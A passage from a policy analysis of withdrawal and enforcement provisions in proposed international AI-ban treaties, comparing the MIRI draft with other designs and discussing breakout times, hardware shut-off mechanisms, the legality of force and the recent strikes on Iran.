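Some published proposals for AI bans borrow the NPT's exit clause but change the notice period, and one does not address withdrawal. The MIRI draft is the most detailed.

### Leaving under the MIRI draft

Article XV of the draft gives the agreement no end date and lets any member withdraw under a supreme-interests clause like the NPT's. A withdrawing member must give twelve months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspections. Unlike the NPT, the article does not require the member to notify the Security Council or explain the events that led it to withdraw, so a government could leave without giving a public reason.

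Unusually, the state must use those twelve months to help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI systems once it has left. It must either move out of the country every cluster of more than 16 H100s and all its equipment for making advanced chips, under the control of someone the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. Inspectors would supervise the destruction and count even a broken chip as working until they had certified that it was destroyed. The article does not mention compensation.

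Article XII still applies to a state after it withdraws. Any member with credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence, or is about to, may take Protective Actions against it, whether or not that state belongs to the agreement. Except in an emergency, members should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its facilities. They may not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. They must also publish their reasons and stop once the danger has passed. Members are not obliged to act and do not need permission beforehand, but the Executive Council reviews each action.

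Scher and colleagues say that the duty to give up hardware goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. They hope it will mean the coalition doesn't have to attack states that have left. In its summary of the draft, MIRI calls the result a process for "orderly withdrawal".

### What a state would gain by leaving

The five countries that left the landmine convention may now lay mines, but a state that left the MIRI agreement would gain no such freedom. It would have no large clusters for training a model and little chance of buying new ones. Under Article XII, it would also still be judged by limits in articles that no longer bound it.

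Leaving would still bring some benefits. The state would no longer have to admit inspectors, restrict its researchers or accept limits that the Executive Council tightened later. It would also be released from members' promise not to treat a properly conducted Protective Action as a provocation or respond with reprisals.

These terms suit a government that resents the inspectors but has no interest in superintelligence. It could show the other members that it was not leaving to build superintelligence by handing over its chips.

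But proving good intentions this way could be extremely expensive. The draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better as advanced, and manufacturers have used that technology since about 2011. South Korea would therefore have to export or disable much of its chip industry, including equipment that has little to do with AI, and few complaints about inspectors would justify that loss.

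Article XV also has no rule for a state whose notice period ends while its clusters are still running. That state would have broken the agreement as a member, but its withdrawal might take effect anyway. Drafters could fix this by making withdrawal conditional on a certificate from the inspectors. But the Executive Council could then keep a state in the agreement indefinitely by refusing to approve a destination for its chips.

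Scher and colleagues write that the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal, but that "in practice, this is challenging." Their example is North Korea, which accepted sanctions in order to get the bomb. In an online discussion, one of the MIRI researchers said they had little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms and expected governments to negotiate over them at length. The researcher put more weight on members' access to supervised chips. That access is a good reason to stay for a government that mainly wants useful AI services, but a weak one for a government that expects superintelligence to be worth far more.

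### Whether the strongest members could leave more easily

Article XV sets the same terms for every member, but the United States and China would have far more control over how those terms are applied. They are the first members of the Executive Council, and perhaps its only ones, although Scher and colleagues leave room for others to negotiate a seat. All the Council's positive decisions require consensus, and Article III makes no exception for cases about a Council member.

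Any member may request a challenge inspection, which is a search of a suspected site at short notice, but the Council must approve it unanimously. Either country could therefore block a search of its own data centres. Under the same rule, it could also block a Council finding that it had broken the agreement or misused a Protective Action.

The draft relies on the United States and China to watch each other instead. Both run their own verification programmes with their intelligence services, and the technical body must give them everything it learns. Both must also approve every monitored training run. Each would probably know a great deal about the other's compliance, but no third country could force an inspection of either.

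The other members have much less protection. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees on it. The Council must circulate its proposals with an explanation, but the remaining members have no vote and no guaranteed time to respond. This deliberately departs from the default rule that a treaty amendment does not bind a member that has not accepted it. The United States and China could lengthen the notice period or abolish the right to withdraw. A member that objected could not escape by leaving, because it would have to give a year's notice.

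Suppose the United States gave notice. It would keep its seat on the Council for the next twelve months and could reject any arrangement for its chips. It would have to surrender far more hardware than almost any other country, but it would also be much better able to ignore the terms. China and the other members could impose sanctions, but to go further they would have to sabotage or attack a nuclear power. If Portugal gave notice, none of these difficulties would arise. It would have few large clusters to give up and no realistic way to replace them. The draft could be coercive for most countries but leaky for the two most capable of building superintelligence.

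MIRI has also published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has almost the same withdrawal article but a broader governing body, an Executive Council of fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold seats without a veto, and the treaty's other members elect the remaining ten. A simple majority can order a challenge inspection, even of an American or Chinese site, though the inspected state must still approve the individual inspectors. An amendment to the main text fails if any member rejects it, so even a small state could block an amendment that removed its right to withdraw.

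This version is fairer to small states, but it would bind the strongest states more tightly, which gives them a reason to refuse it. Scher and colleagues defend the two-member Council by saying that it reflects who has power over AI and can change the rules quickly. Their argument is reasonable as a prediction of what Washington and Beijing would sign, but a smaller country could still worry that the two could bind it to terms it had never accepted.

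### How other proposals treat withdrawal

Four other designs show the range of proposals. Finke recommends a temporary limit on training compute. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a full draft treaty that prohibits AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which governments would pause a model's development only if public AI safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable. Under the fourth design, middle powers, meaning countries that cannot compete with the United States or China in AI, would form a coalition and pressure both to stop.

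| Proposal | Exit rule | Notice | Consequence for a state that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | Withdrawal for supreme interests; no end date | 12 months | Must give up large clusters and chip-making equipment; remains open to Protective Actions |
| Finke | Withdrawal after extraordinary events; five-year term, with a possible two-year extension | 4 months | None stated |
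| Miotti | Withdrawal for supreme interests, with a statement of the events | 6 months | None stated |
| Scholefield and colleagues | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Middle-power coalition | None stated in its summary | None stated | No separate rule for leavers; outsiders face trade restrictions, then sanctions and, in extreme cases, force |

Miotti's draft treaty is a leaky ban in the sense used here. Its withdrawal clause is close to the NPT's, except that notice goes to the UN secretary-general and lasts six months. A state that left could resume training immediately, and the treaty gives the remaining members no special power to respond. Members must report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council and settle their disputes peacefully. They also promise to negotiate over an enforcement agency, which might one day have stronger powers. The treaty would take effect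 after only two ratifications, so at first most of the states able to build advanced AI might not belong to it.

Finke's fixed term gives a dissatisfied member an alternative to withdrawal. During the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state that wanted to be free of the limits could therefore wait for the deadline and refuse an extension, without needing extraordinary events to justify leaving. Its refusal might end the ban for everyone, unless the parties had agreed in advance that a smaller group could decide. Finke also warns that developers who expected the ban to lapse could spend its last years preparing to resume. He leaves to future work how to handle a withdrawal that the other parties considered illegitimate.

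The conditional treaty does not mention withdrawal. Scholefield and colleagues offer a list of provisions, not a finished text, so they may have left exit to the eventual drafters. But if governments signed a treaty without a withdrawal clause, members would normally have no right to leave under the Vienna Convention's default rule. The least detailed of the five proposals would then be the strictest about withdrawal on paper. In practice, a government might have little need to withdraw. The treaty makes each state responsible for enforcing a pause, so a government could stay in and let its developers continue.

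The middle-power plan would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, even if neither superpower had joined. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders. They would also agree on red lines for dangerous AI research and a penalty for crossing each one, with penalties rising from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. A state that left would presumably face the same restrictions as any other outsider.

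The main danger to the plan is that members might leave under pressure. The United States could threaten or reward them one at a time, and each would weigh an immediate American penalty against a share of a distant benefit. One of the plan's designers has accepted that the first version did not address this, and suggested very heavy penalties for defection. These might hold the coalition together, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join, as Helfer's insurance theory predicts.

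### Hardware that stops working when a state leaves

Most of these clauses depend on a departing state keeping its promises. Scher and colleagues mention three physical measures that would not depend on this, though their draft includes none of them. Each would let other states disable or seize a member's chips if it left.

In the simplest version, American and Chinese officials would install shut-off switches in each other's large clusters, so that either government could permanently disable the other's chips. Each government would have to admit the other's engineers to some of its most sensitive sites. The switches would have to keep working after a hostile government had expelled the inspectors and cut the communication lines. A government planning to withdraw would have months or years to look for ways to bypass them.

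Such switches could also make a crisis worse. A false alarm or a hacker could permanently destroy the chips that a country's hospitals and businesses relied on for ordinary AI services. As long as both sets of switches worked, each government would hesitate to use them because the other could retaliate in kind. But if one government secretly disabled the switches in its own clusters, it could shut down its rival's clusters without fear of retaliation and take a commanding lead.

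Renewable licences would disable a withdrawing state's chips without anyone having to send a signal to a hostile site. Manufacturers would build a lock into every new AI chip, and the chip would run only while several parties kept renewing its licence. If a state withdrew, the others would stop renewing. The licences would have to be short, since a state that left just after a renewal could use its chips until the licence ran out. A 90-day licence would do little to stop a training run that took one month.

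The parties would also have to choose how many approvals a chip needs. Suppose there are five keyholders who act independently, and each has a 2% chance in a given year of wrongly withholding approval, perhaps to win a trade dispute. If chips need all five approvals, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is nearly 10% a year. If any three are enough, it falls below 0.01%. But a departing state that held one key would then need approval from only two of the other four keyholders to keep its chips running.

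Locks built into new chips would not restrict older ones. Scher and colleagues say that measures like these could become available "with a little technological investment", but they are more cautious about tracking existing chips. Owners could decline to install the necessary updates, and the security of today's chips would probably not withstand a determined government. Scholefield and colleagues rank hardware-based verification as the least feasible of the four methods they consider for checking compliance, behind inspections, remote sensing and the tracking of customs and financial data. A lock is harder to build than hardware that only reports to inspectors, because it has to resist its owner's engineers.

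Under the third measure, members would place important AI infrastructure in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew. The host would need enormous amounts of electricity and enough independence to resist the owner's threats, and the owner would have to trust it with sensitive data. If the owner withdrew, the host might side with it. The host might also withdraw from the agreement itself and keep the chips, which would give another country the means to build superintelligence. Forethought, a research organisation, mentions the related idea of locking in an agreement by putting American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

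Despite their faults, these measures are the drafts' best answer to the choice between a leaky and a coercive ban. A member that accepted a shut-off switch would have agreed to a way of restraining it, and the others could use the switch without resorting to bombing. But the arrangement would give great power to whoever held the keys. If only the United States and China held them, other members would depend on those two even more than they do under the Executive Council.

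### How much time the others would have

Force or a shut-off switch is useful only if the other members act before the departing state finishes. The notice period and the breakout time, which is how long the state needs to build the forbidden system, must together exceed the time the others need to detect the project, decide what to do and carry it out:

notice + breakout > detection + decision + action

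The sum assumes that the state starts work only after the notice period ends. Any preparation during that period shortens the breakout time left afterward.

According to Finke, the fastest planned schedule for building a one-gigawatt data centre is twelve months, and the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four. A state would also need time to train a model. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI draft's ceiling, would take 100,000 H100s about a month at 40% of full speed. Nobody knows how many runs superintelligence would require or how large they would have to be, so one month is only an illustration of a fast breakout.

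| What the state does | Time from notice, or from the start of work, to the end of training |
|---|---|
| Gives 12 months' notice, then trains in a data centre it has kept | 13 months |
| Gives 4 months' notice, then trains in a data centre it has kept | 5 months |
| Gives 4 months' notice, then builds a data centre in 4 months | 9 months |
| Gives 4 months' notice and starts a 12-month building project the same day | 13 months |
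| Gives no notice and takes over a monitored data centre | 1 month |
| Gives no notice and secretly builds a data centre in 4 months | 5 months, less the time before anyone notices |

The worst case for the other members is that the withdrawing state seizes a monitored data centre. They would know almost immediately, because the inspectors would be locked out, but they would have only a month to respond before a training run there could finish. The IAEA's board took longer than that, about six weeks, just to refer North Korea to the Security Council after the country expelled inspectors at the end of 2002.

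To speed up the response, the MIRI draft gives a member accused of cheating five days to explain itself and requires it to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's decision to inspect. Formal checks could therefore take about a week, plus however long the Council spent deciding. A member that did not want to wait could take a Protective Action on its own judgement. This would be faster, but it would make an attack based on mistaken evidence more likely. The middle-power plan saves time by having states agree in advance on the penalty for crossing each red line.

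A secret project gives other states more time in total, but most of it may pass before they notice. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to detect sites with more than 10,000 H100s by their size, power supply and heat, so inspectors would have a good chance of finding a new site for 100,000 chips. Smaller violations would be harder to detect, because about 1,000 H100s could exceed the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in a month and would fit inside an existing building, with no construction to observe.

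Breakout time might also shrink as the ban aged. If training methods improved by only 30% a year despite the restrictions on research, after ten years a developer would need only about a fourteenth of the computing power to get the same result. The one-month run would then take about two days. A notice period fixed in the treaty would not shrink, but it would help only if the withdrawing state gave notice.

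Finke chose four months' notice so that members could respond in time to a country outside the agreement, not to catch a departing state. In his scenario, the outside country has obtained enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre. The members need to be free of the limits before it is finished. If the data centre took four months to build and withdrawal required twelve months' notice, the outsider would have it for eight months before any member could lawfully respond by training a larger model. If it took twelve months to build, four months' notice would leave the members eight months to prepare.

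A long notice period protects members from a state that leaves, but it also delays their response to a state that never joined. The better choice depends on whether the coalition can stop outsiders. MIRI assumes it can, by controlling the chip supply and using force if necessary, so its draft holds members for a year. Finke assumes members can't reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power, so he lets them return to the race sooner.

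Removing the hardware would delay a withdrawing state more than any notice period could. A state that had really surrendered its clusters and factories would need to obtain chips before it could use a data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. Access to these supervised chips makes membership attractive, but a state could seize them when it withdraws.

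## Using force against a state that leaves

If a state withdrew from an AI ban, kept its chips and started training a forbidden model, the MIRI draft would allow any member to respond with Protective Actions, which go as far as air strikes. International law would probably forbid most such strikes. Their success would depend largely on which state had left.

### What international law permits

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. A state would not lose this protection by leaving an AI ban, because the protection comes from the Charter. Other states could lawfully use force against it only in self-defence, with the Security Council's authorisation, or with its own consent.

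Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first. The usual test comes from a dispute in 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many governments accept that this allows a state to pre-empt an imminent attack, but few accept a right to prevent one that might happen years later. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from eventually building a bomb, the Security Council condemned it unanimously. In 2004, the UN panel that wanted immediate inspections of any state leaving the NPT likewise held that a state could act alone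 against an imminent threat but had to take a more distant one to the Council.

Most attacks on a state that had left an AI ban would be preventive, because a government still building its data centre is months away from a finished model, and nobody can say whether that model would be dangerous. Some lawyers argue that a threat is imminent once the victim is about to lose its last chance to stop it. This argument would help the ban's members, since the final weeks of a training run might be their last chance. But they would have to predict which run would produce superintelligence, which nobody can do reliably.

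Self-defence also requires an armed attack. A government that planned to dominate the world with superintelligence might be preparing one, but a government that lost control of its system, which is what MIRI mainly fears, would be causing an accident. International law has a doctrine of necessity for emergencies that don't involve an attack. A standard example is Britain's 1967 bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked foreign tanker that was leaking oil off its coast. But necessity cannot excuse aggression against another state, and bombing a working data centre on foreign soil is very different from bombing an abandoned ship at sea.

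Article XII of the MIRI draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Scher and colleagues also cite Chapter VII as a precedent, but it gives powers to the Security Council and none to individual states. Their other examples include Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. These examples show that states use force to stop weapons programmes, but they do not show that the law allows it. The members' promise to tolerate proper Protective Actions would make fewer governments likely to object, but it could not remove the rights of a state outside the agreement. Under Article 103, Charter obligations also prevail over those in any other treaty.

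The Security Council could authorise force without waiting for an armed attack, but any permanent member could veto the resolution, even one about its own conduct. The United States and China could therefore block force against themselves, and Russia could block it against a friendly government. The permanent members might do better to pass a resolution when the ban took effect, while they still agreed, as Goldschmidt proposed for the NPT.

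Drafters could instead ask every state, when it joins, to consent to future strikes. A state can allow foreign forces to operate on its territory, and the Vienna Convention lets a treaty specify that some obligations continue after withdrawal. But it is doubtful that a government could give irrevocable consent to being bombed decades later. Many states would also refuse to sign.

### Yudkowsky's case for predictable force

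In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky compares enforcing an AI ban to enforcing ordinary law. Taxation ultimately rests on force, but people know that nobody will shoot them if they pay. He wants force against forbidden AI projects to be similarly "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". If every government knows in advance what the ban's members will attack, he argues, they may never have to attack anything.

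Yudkowsky gives the example of North Korea, which he says is believed to have about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he says diplomats should tell it that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that they will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since it would not expect to survive the consequences. He also thinks that the mere possibility of a nuclear response shouldn't be allowed to "shatter a setup that protects all life on Earth".

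Yudkowsky insists on blunt warnings because misunderstood warnings have led to wars. On one historical view, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic language as a sign that it would not fight. Saddam Hussein may have similarly misread American diplomats before invading Kuwait in 1990.

A large data centre is hard to build by accident, so a government could easily avoid this kind of attack if the rule were clear. The MIRI draft sets precise limits on chips and training, but it lets each member judge for itself whether another state "imminently intends" to violate them, and the Executive Council can change the limits after a state has left. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that governments often make exceptions to their own rules, so force is not predictable just because a state uses it. The same objection applies to a coalition of states.

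### Whether the threat would be credible

Critics doubt that the enforcers would carry out their threats. One pointed to the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances about its sovereignty from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, and neither the United States nor Britain sent troops to fight. The critic saw a wider pattern of governments making grand commitments, retreating and calling the result a success.

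Others answered that nobody thought the invasion of Ukraine threatened all of humanity, and that Ukraine's supporters still sent large amounts of weapons. The American attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 also count against the claim that enforcers always back down. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the critic's point is much stronger for states that have them.

Other countries have struck nuclear-armed states without suffering a nuclear response. India bombed targets in Pakistan in 2019 and 2025, and Ukraine destroyed Russian strategic bombers with drones in June 2025. These attacks support Yudkowsky's guess about North Korea. But Pakistan and Russia did not think their governments' survival was at stake, whereas North Korea might see a strike on a prized AI project as the start of a campaign to overthrow its government. Russia, which signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea in 2024,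 might also get involved.

How dangerous a data centre must be to justify a strike depends on the size of the state's nuclear arsenal. Suppose a strike on North Korea has a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war that would kill 50 million people, or 5 million expected deaths. If the data centre might otherwise lead to the death of all eight billion people, striking saves lives on average when the chance of that is above about 0.06%, or one in 1,600. A nuclear war with Russia or China might kill five billion, which, at the same 10% chance of war, raises the threshold to about 6%. A government that used these thresholds and put the danger from one illegal data centre at 1% would attack North Korea but not Russia. These figures assume that the strike always stops the project. If it succeeded only half the time, both thresholds would double.

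The numbers are invented, but they show why the threat would be least credible against the strongest states. Its credibility also depends on how much leaders fear superintelligence. A leader who put the danger at one in 10,000 would not attack even North Korea, and North Korea's leaders might guess that.

Force also needs a target, and one critic suggested that a country such as Russia could avoid presenting one by spreading its training across tens of thousands of ordinary servers in many places. Suppose each server can perform 10^13 operations a second, about a hundredth of what an H100 can do. At 40% of full speed, 50,000 servers would need about two months to reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but nearly 16 years to reach 10^26. Slow connections between the sites would make both take longer. A state could therefore break the ban's rules fairly easily with scattered servers, but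 would struggle to train a much larger model that way.

This protection would fade as algorithms improved. If researchers improved training methods by 30% a year, the 16-year job would take about 14 months after a decade. If they kept to the historical rate of threefold improvement a year, it would take less than a month after five years. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of about seven on its own. Air strikes on data centres would not undo such discoveries, so a ban that relied on strikes would also have to keep its restrictions on research working.

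### The attacks on Iran

Iran is the best recent test of using force to stop a forbidden programme, although it was still a member of the NPT when the attacks began. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that day and the visit never happened. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

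The United States joined Israel's attack on Iran nine days after it began. Both attackers claimed self-defence, and Israel also argued that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran, which had fired missiles at it twice in 2024. The campaign was closer to prevention than to pre-emption, because it was an attempt to stop a nuclear weapon that Iran had not built. The Security Council neither authorised nor condemned it.

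On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, striking Tehran and other cities. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its hold on the Strait of Hormuz. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, but that the 60 days allowed for a final agreement ran out on 17 August. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that this second war also damaged nuclear facilities.

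The first campaign of strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025, Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters on 19 November in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. It has also not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. In the previous quarter, the IAEA had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming his country for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

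Both sides have a point. Iran chose to keep the inspectors out and is still obliged to admit them, but inspectors were working in the country until the bombing started. Similarly, United Nations inspectors left Iraq just before the American and British bombing of December 1998 and did not return for almost four years.

Bombing a departing state's AI project would destroy chips, but someone could carry away the trained model, a file of perhaps a few terabytes, on a handful of drives. If the government then expelled the inspectors, the other treaty members would know less about the most dangerous part of the project than they had before the attack.

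Members may also have to use force repeatedly. In July 2025, the Pentagon estimated that the first strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by one to two years. The second war began less than nine months after the first, though it had wider aims, so its timing does not show how fast Iran rebuilt. But if each round of strikes set a programme back by two years, members would need fifteen rounds to hold back one determined state for 30 years.

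### Whether force kept Iran in the treaty

In September 2026, Iranian legislators submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran had not decided whether to leave and that its choice would depend on American behaviour. In October, the foreign ministry's spokesman said Iran was still a member "for now" and aware of its obligations. He called the debate about leaving very serious and complained that Iran had been attacked while it belonged to the treaty, according to Sputnik Iran's *بقائی* (2026).

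By mid-November, members of Iran's parliament were debating both withdrawal and a change in nuclear doctrine, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On 23 November, Ebrahim Azizi, head of parliament's national security committee, said legislators had registered several withdrawal bills and could act urgently once the country's leaders agreed. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported this in *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026), along with Rezaei's statement that Iran might leave the treaty if hostilities resumed.

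Iran was still a member more than seventeen months after the first strikes, and its officials were using the threat of withdrawal to discourage more. Fear may have helped keep it in, because other governments would probably read a notice of withdrawal as a decision to build a bomb. But the strikes also gave supporters of withdrawal their best argument, that membership did not protect Iran.

The idea of Iran leaving the treaty predates the attacks. Joyner wrote about a possible Iranian withdrawal in 2012, and Iran threatened to leave in 2020 during a dispute with European governments. The return of United Nations sanctions in September 2025 also gave Iran a grievance unrelated to the bombing. Iran can escape most of the treaty's effects without leaving. It already keeps inspectors away from its most important sites, and a formal exit would add little except legal freedom and a greater risk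 of attack.

Attacks on members' nuclear sites have not yet driven any state out of the NPT, but they have driven at least one to work in secret. Iraq stayed in the treaty after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, but then started a secret enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Syria also stayed in after Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007, and is not known to have tried to build another.

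Iran's experience shows that a state can suffer an attack without leaving a treaty, and that attackers who destroy facilities can lose sight of what remains. It cannot show what Iran would have done without the strikes. It is also a poor test of Yudkowsky's proposal, because the attackers were two of Iran's enemies rather than a coalition applying an agreed rule. US President Donald Trump had given Iran 60 days to make a deal, and the bombing began on what he called day 61. But another round of talks was due two days later, so an Iranian official could reasonably have believed there was still time to avoid an attack.

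### Deterrence without a treaty

States might use force against one another's AI projects even if they never agreed to a ban. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that bids for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage the attempt, because they could not risk losing to that state or to an AI it failed to control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the leading powers.

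The sabotage would start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If these failed, a rival could attack the data centre's power supply or bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear to one another and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to a wider war.

Critics object that comparing mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to nuclear deterrence is misleading. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, based on intelligence about a project that may look much like ordinary AI development. It might act too late because it missed an advance in algorithms, or too early because it misread a commercial training run. Sabotage might also only delay a rival, which could respond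 by spreading its chips out or moving them underground. And a government that expected sabotage might treat any serious computer failure as an attack.

A ban could reduce some of these dangers. Inspectors would give governments better information than spies could, a published compute limit would be clearer than a "bid for dominance", and an accused state would have a chance to explain itself. The law on force would be the same in either case. But a ban would also threaten states that MAIM would probably ignore. A country with 1,000 H100s could break the MIRI draft's training limit without being a contender for global dominance. A ban might make an attack between great powers less likely while exposing more small countries to pressure.

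### Who could be coerced

Much of the disagreement about a coercive ban arises because people imagine using force against different states. A state's ability to resist depends mainly on whether it can make its own chips and whether it has nuclear weapons.

| Measure | Small chip importer | Middle power without nuclear weapons | Nuclear-armed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | Stops growth at once, but existing chips last for years | Weaker if the state has large stocks or its own factories | Effective against states that import chips; weak against the United States and China |
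| Economic sanctions | Often hard to bear for long | Costly for both sides; may bring a bargain | Unlikely to be enough by themselves |
| Cyber sabotage | Probably causes delay | Probably causes delay | Causes delay, with a risk of retaliation |
| Seizing chips or bombing data centres | Feasible, but rarely necessary | Feasible, but may start a war and end inspections | Could start a nuclear war |

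A small importer would be the easiest state to restrain. If it had 1,000 H100s and could buy no more, it would need about eight years to train a model with 10^26 FLOP at 40% of full speed. The other members would have time to negotiate, impose sanctions and wait. But they could not rely on chip failures alone, because even if half of the remaining chips failed every three years, the country would take about 18 years to fall to the draft's limit of 16 chips.

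Middle powers vary more. Iran endured decades of sanctions, but they helped persuade it to accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. It kept to those limits until after the United States abandoned the agreement in 2018. This suggests that economic pressure works better when it comes with an offer and the enforcers keep their own commitments. The Netherlands or South Korea could also retaliate by restricting the chip supply. Bombing either country would be absurd for most members, since both are American allies.

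North Korea and Pakistan could probably deter a bombing campaign with their nuclear weapons, but neither can manufacture anything like an H100. Refusing to sell them chips and stopping smugglers would therefore be safer and more effective than the strike in Yudkowsky's example. The same is largely true of Russia.

Only the United States and China have both a nuclear arsenal and an AI industry that the other members could not quickly cut off. Scher and colleagues note that China already makes some notable AI chips. Their draft lets the Executive Council cap annual chip production, partly so that no member can stockpile chips and then leave. Such a cap could limit how many chips either power had when it withdrew. If one of them left anyway, the other could sabotage its data centres or threaten to resume its own AI development, but it could not bomb those data centres without risking the kind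 of catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent.

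## Whether the dilemma pushes the enforcing authority toward more coercion

An authority that cannot safely use force against a state after it leaves the treaty has good reason to restrain that state beforehand. Some critics of AI bans expect the authority to keep adding controls for this reason, until it has far more power over states and people than its founders agreed to.

### The chain from exit to coercion

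The predicted escalation starts with the fear that a member will leave and build superintelligence. To prevent this, the other members attach conditions to leaving, such as giving up chips. A state might ignore the conditions, or might never have joined, so the members also claim a right to act against non-parties. They need early warning to act in time, so they spy on countries they suspect. A warning is little use against a state that already has everything it needs, so they limit the hardware that even loyal members may own. A state with little hardware might still succeed with better training methods, so they restrict that research and track the people who can do it.

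The MIRI draft already contains all of these measures, but Scher and colleagues justify only some of them by the danger of withdrawal.

| Measure | Place in the MIRI draft | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on leaving | Article XV | To make force against a departing state less necessary |
| Force against non-parties | Article XII | A superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone |
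| Spying on non-parties | Article X, which encourages it but does not require it | States need evidence of secret projects |
| Limits on members' hardware | Articles VI and VII | To prevent secret training and a quick breakout after withdrawal |
| Limits on research and researchers | Articles VIII and IX | Better methods would make the compute limits useless |

The hardware rules address the risk of withdrawal most explicitly. Under Article VI, a member that wants to buy chip-making equipment from another member needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which must consider the risk that the buyer will withdraw. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Its factories could then keep replacing its AI chips, which are useful for only a few years.

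Article VII lets the technical body choose how to verify what chips are doing. One listed option is a remote shut-off that the Council could use whenever it could not confirm compliance. A member could therefore lose the use of its chips without having given notice of withdrawal or been caught cheating.

States that signed the draft would have agreed to these measures, so they would count as drift only if they kept growing afterwards. That growth is conjecture, and so is the idea that fear of exit would cause it, because members would want to watch and stop outsiders even if no member ever left.

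The draft leaves room for tighter controls. The technical body can widen the definition of dangerous AI activities, subject to a veto by either Council member. Scher and colleagues expect that the cut-off for unmonitored clusters might have to fall from 16 H100s to eight, and that research limits might have to cover approaches to AI other than machine learning. They also mention banning non-parties from renting chips over the internet. Other provisions restrain the authority. For example, it may carry out no more than 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, although the Council can change that number.

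### Pressure from cheaper AI

If every state joined the ban and nobody doubted that they would all stay, the members could drop the conditions on leaving and stop worrying about who bought chip-making equipment. But they would still have to tighten their controls over time if AI became cheaper to train.

The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times its monitoring threshold of 10^22. An unmonitored run can therefore match today's largest permitted run once the compute needed for a given capability has fallen a hundredfold. That would take about 4.2 years if the compute needed falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, and about 2.6 years if it falls sixfold.

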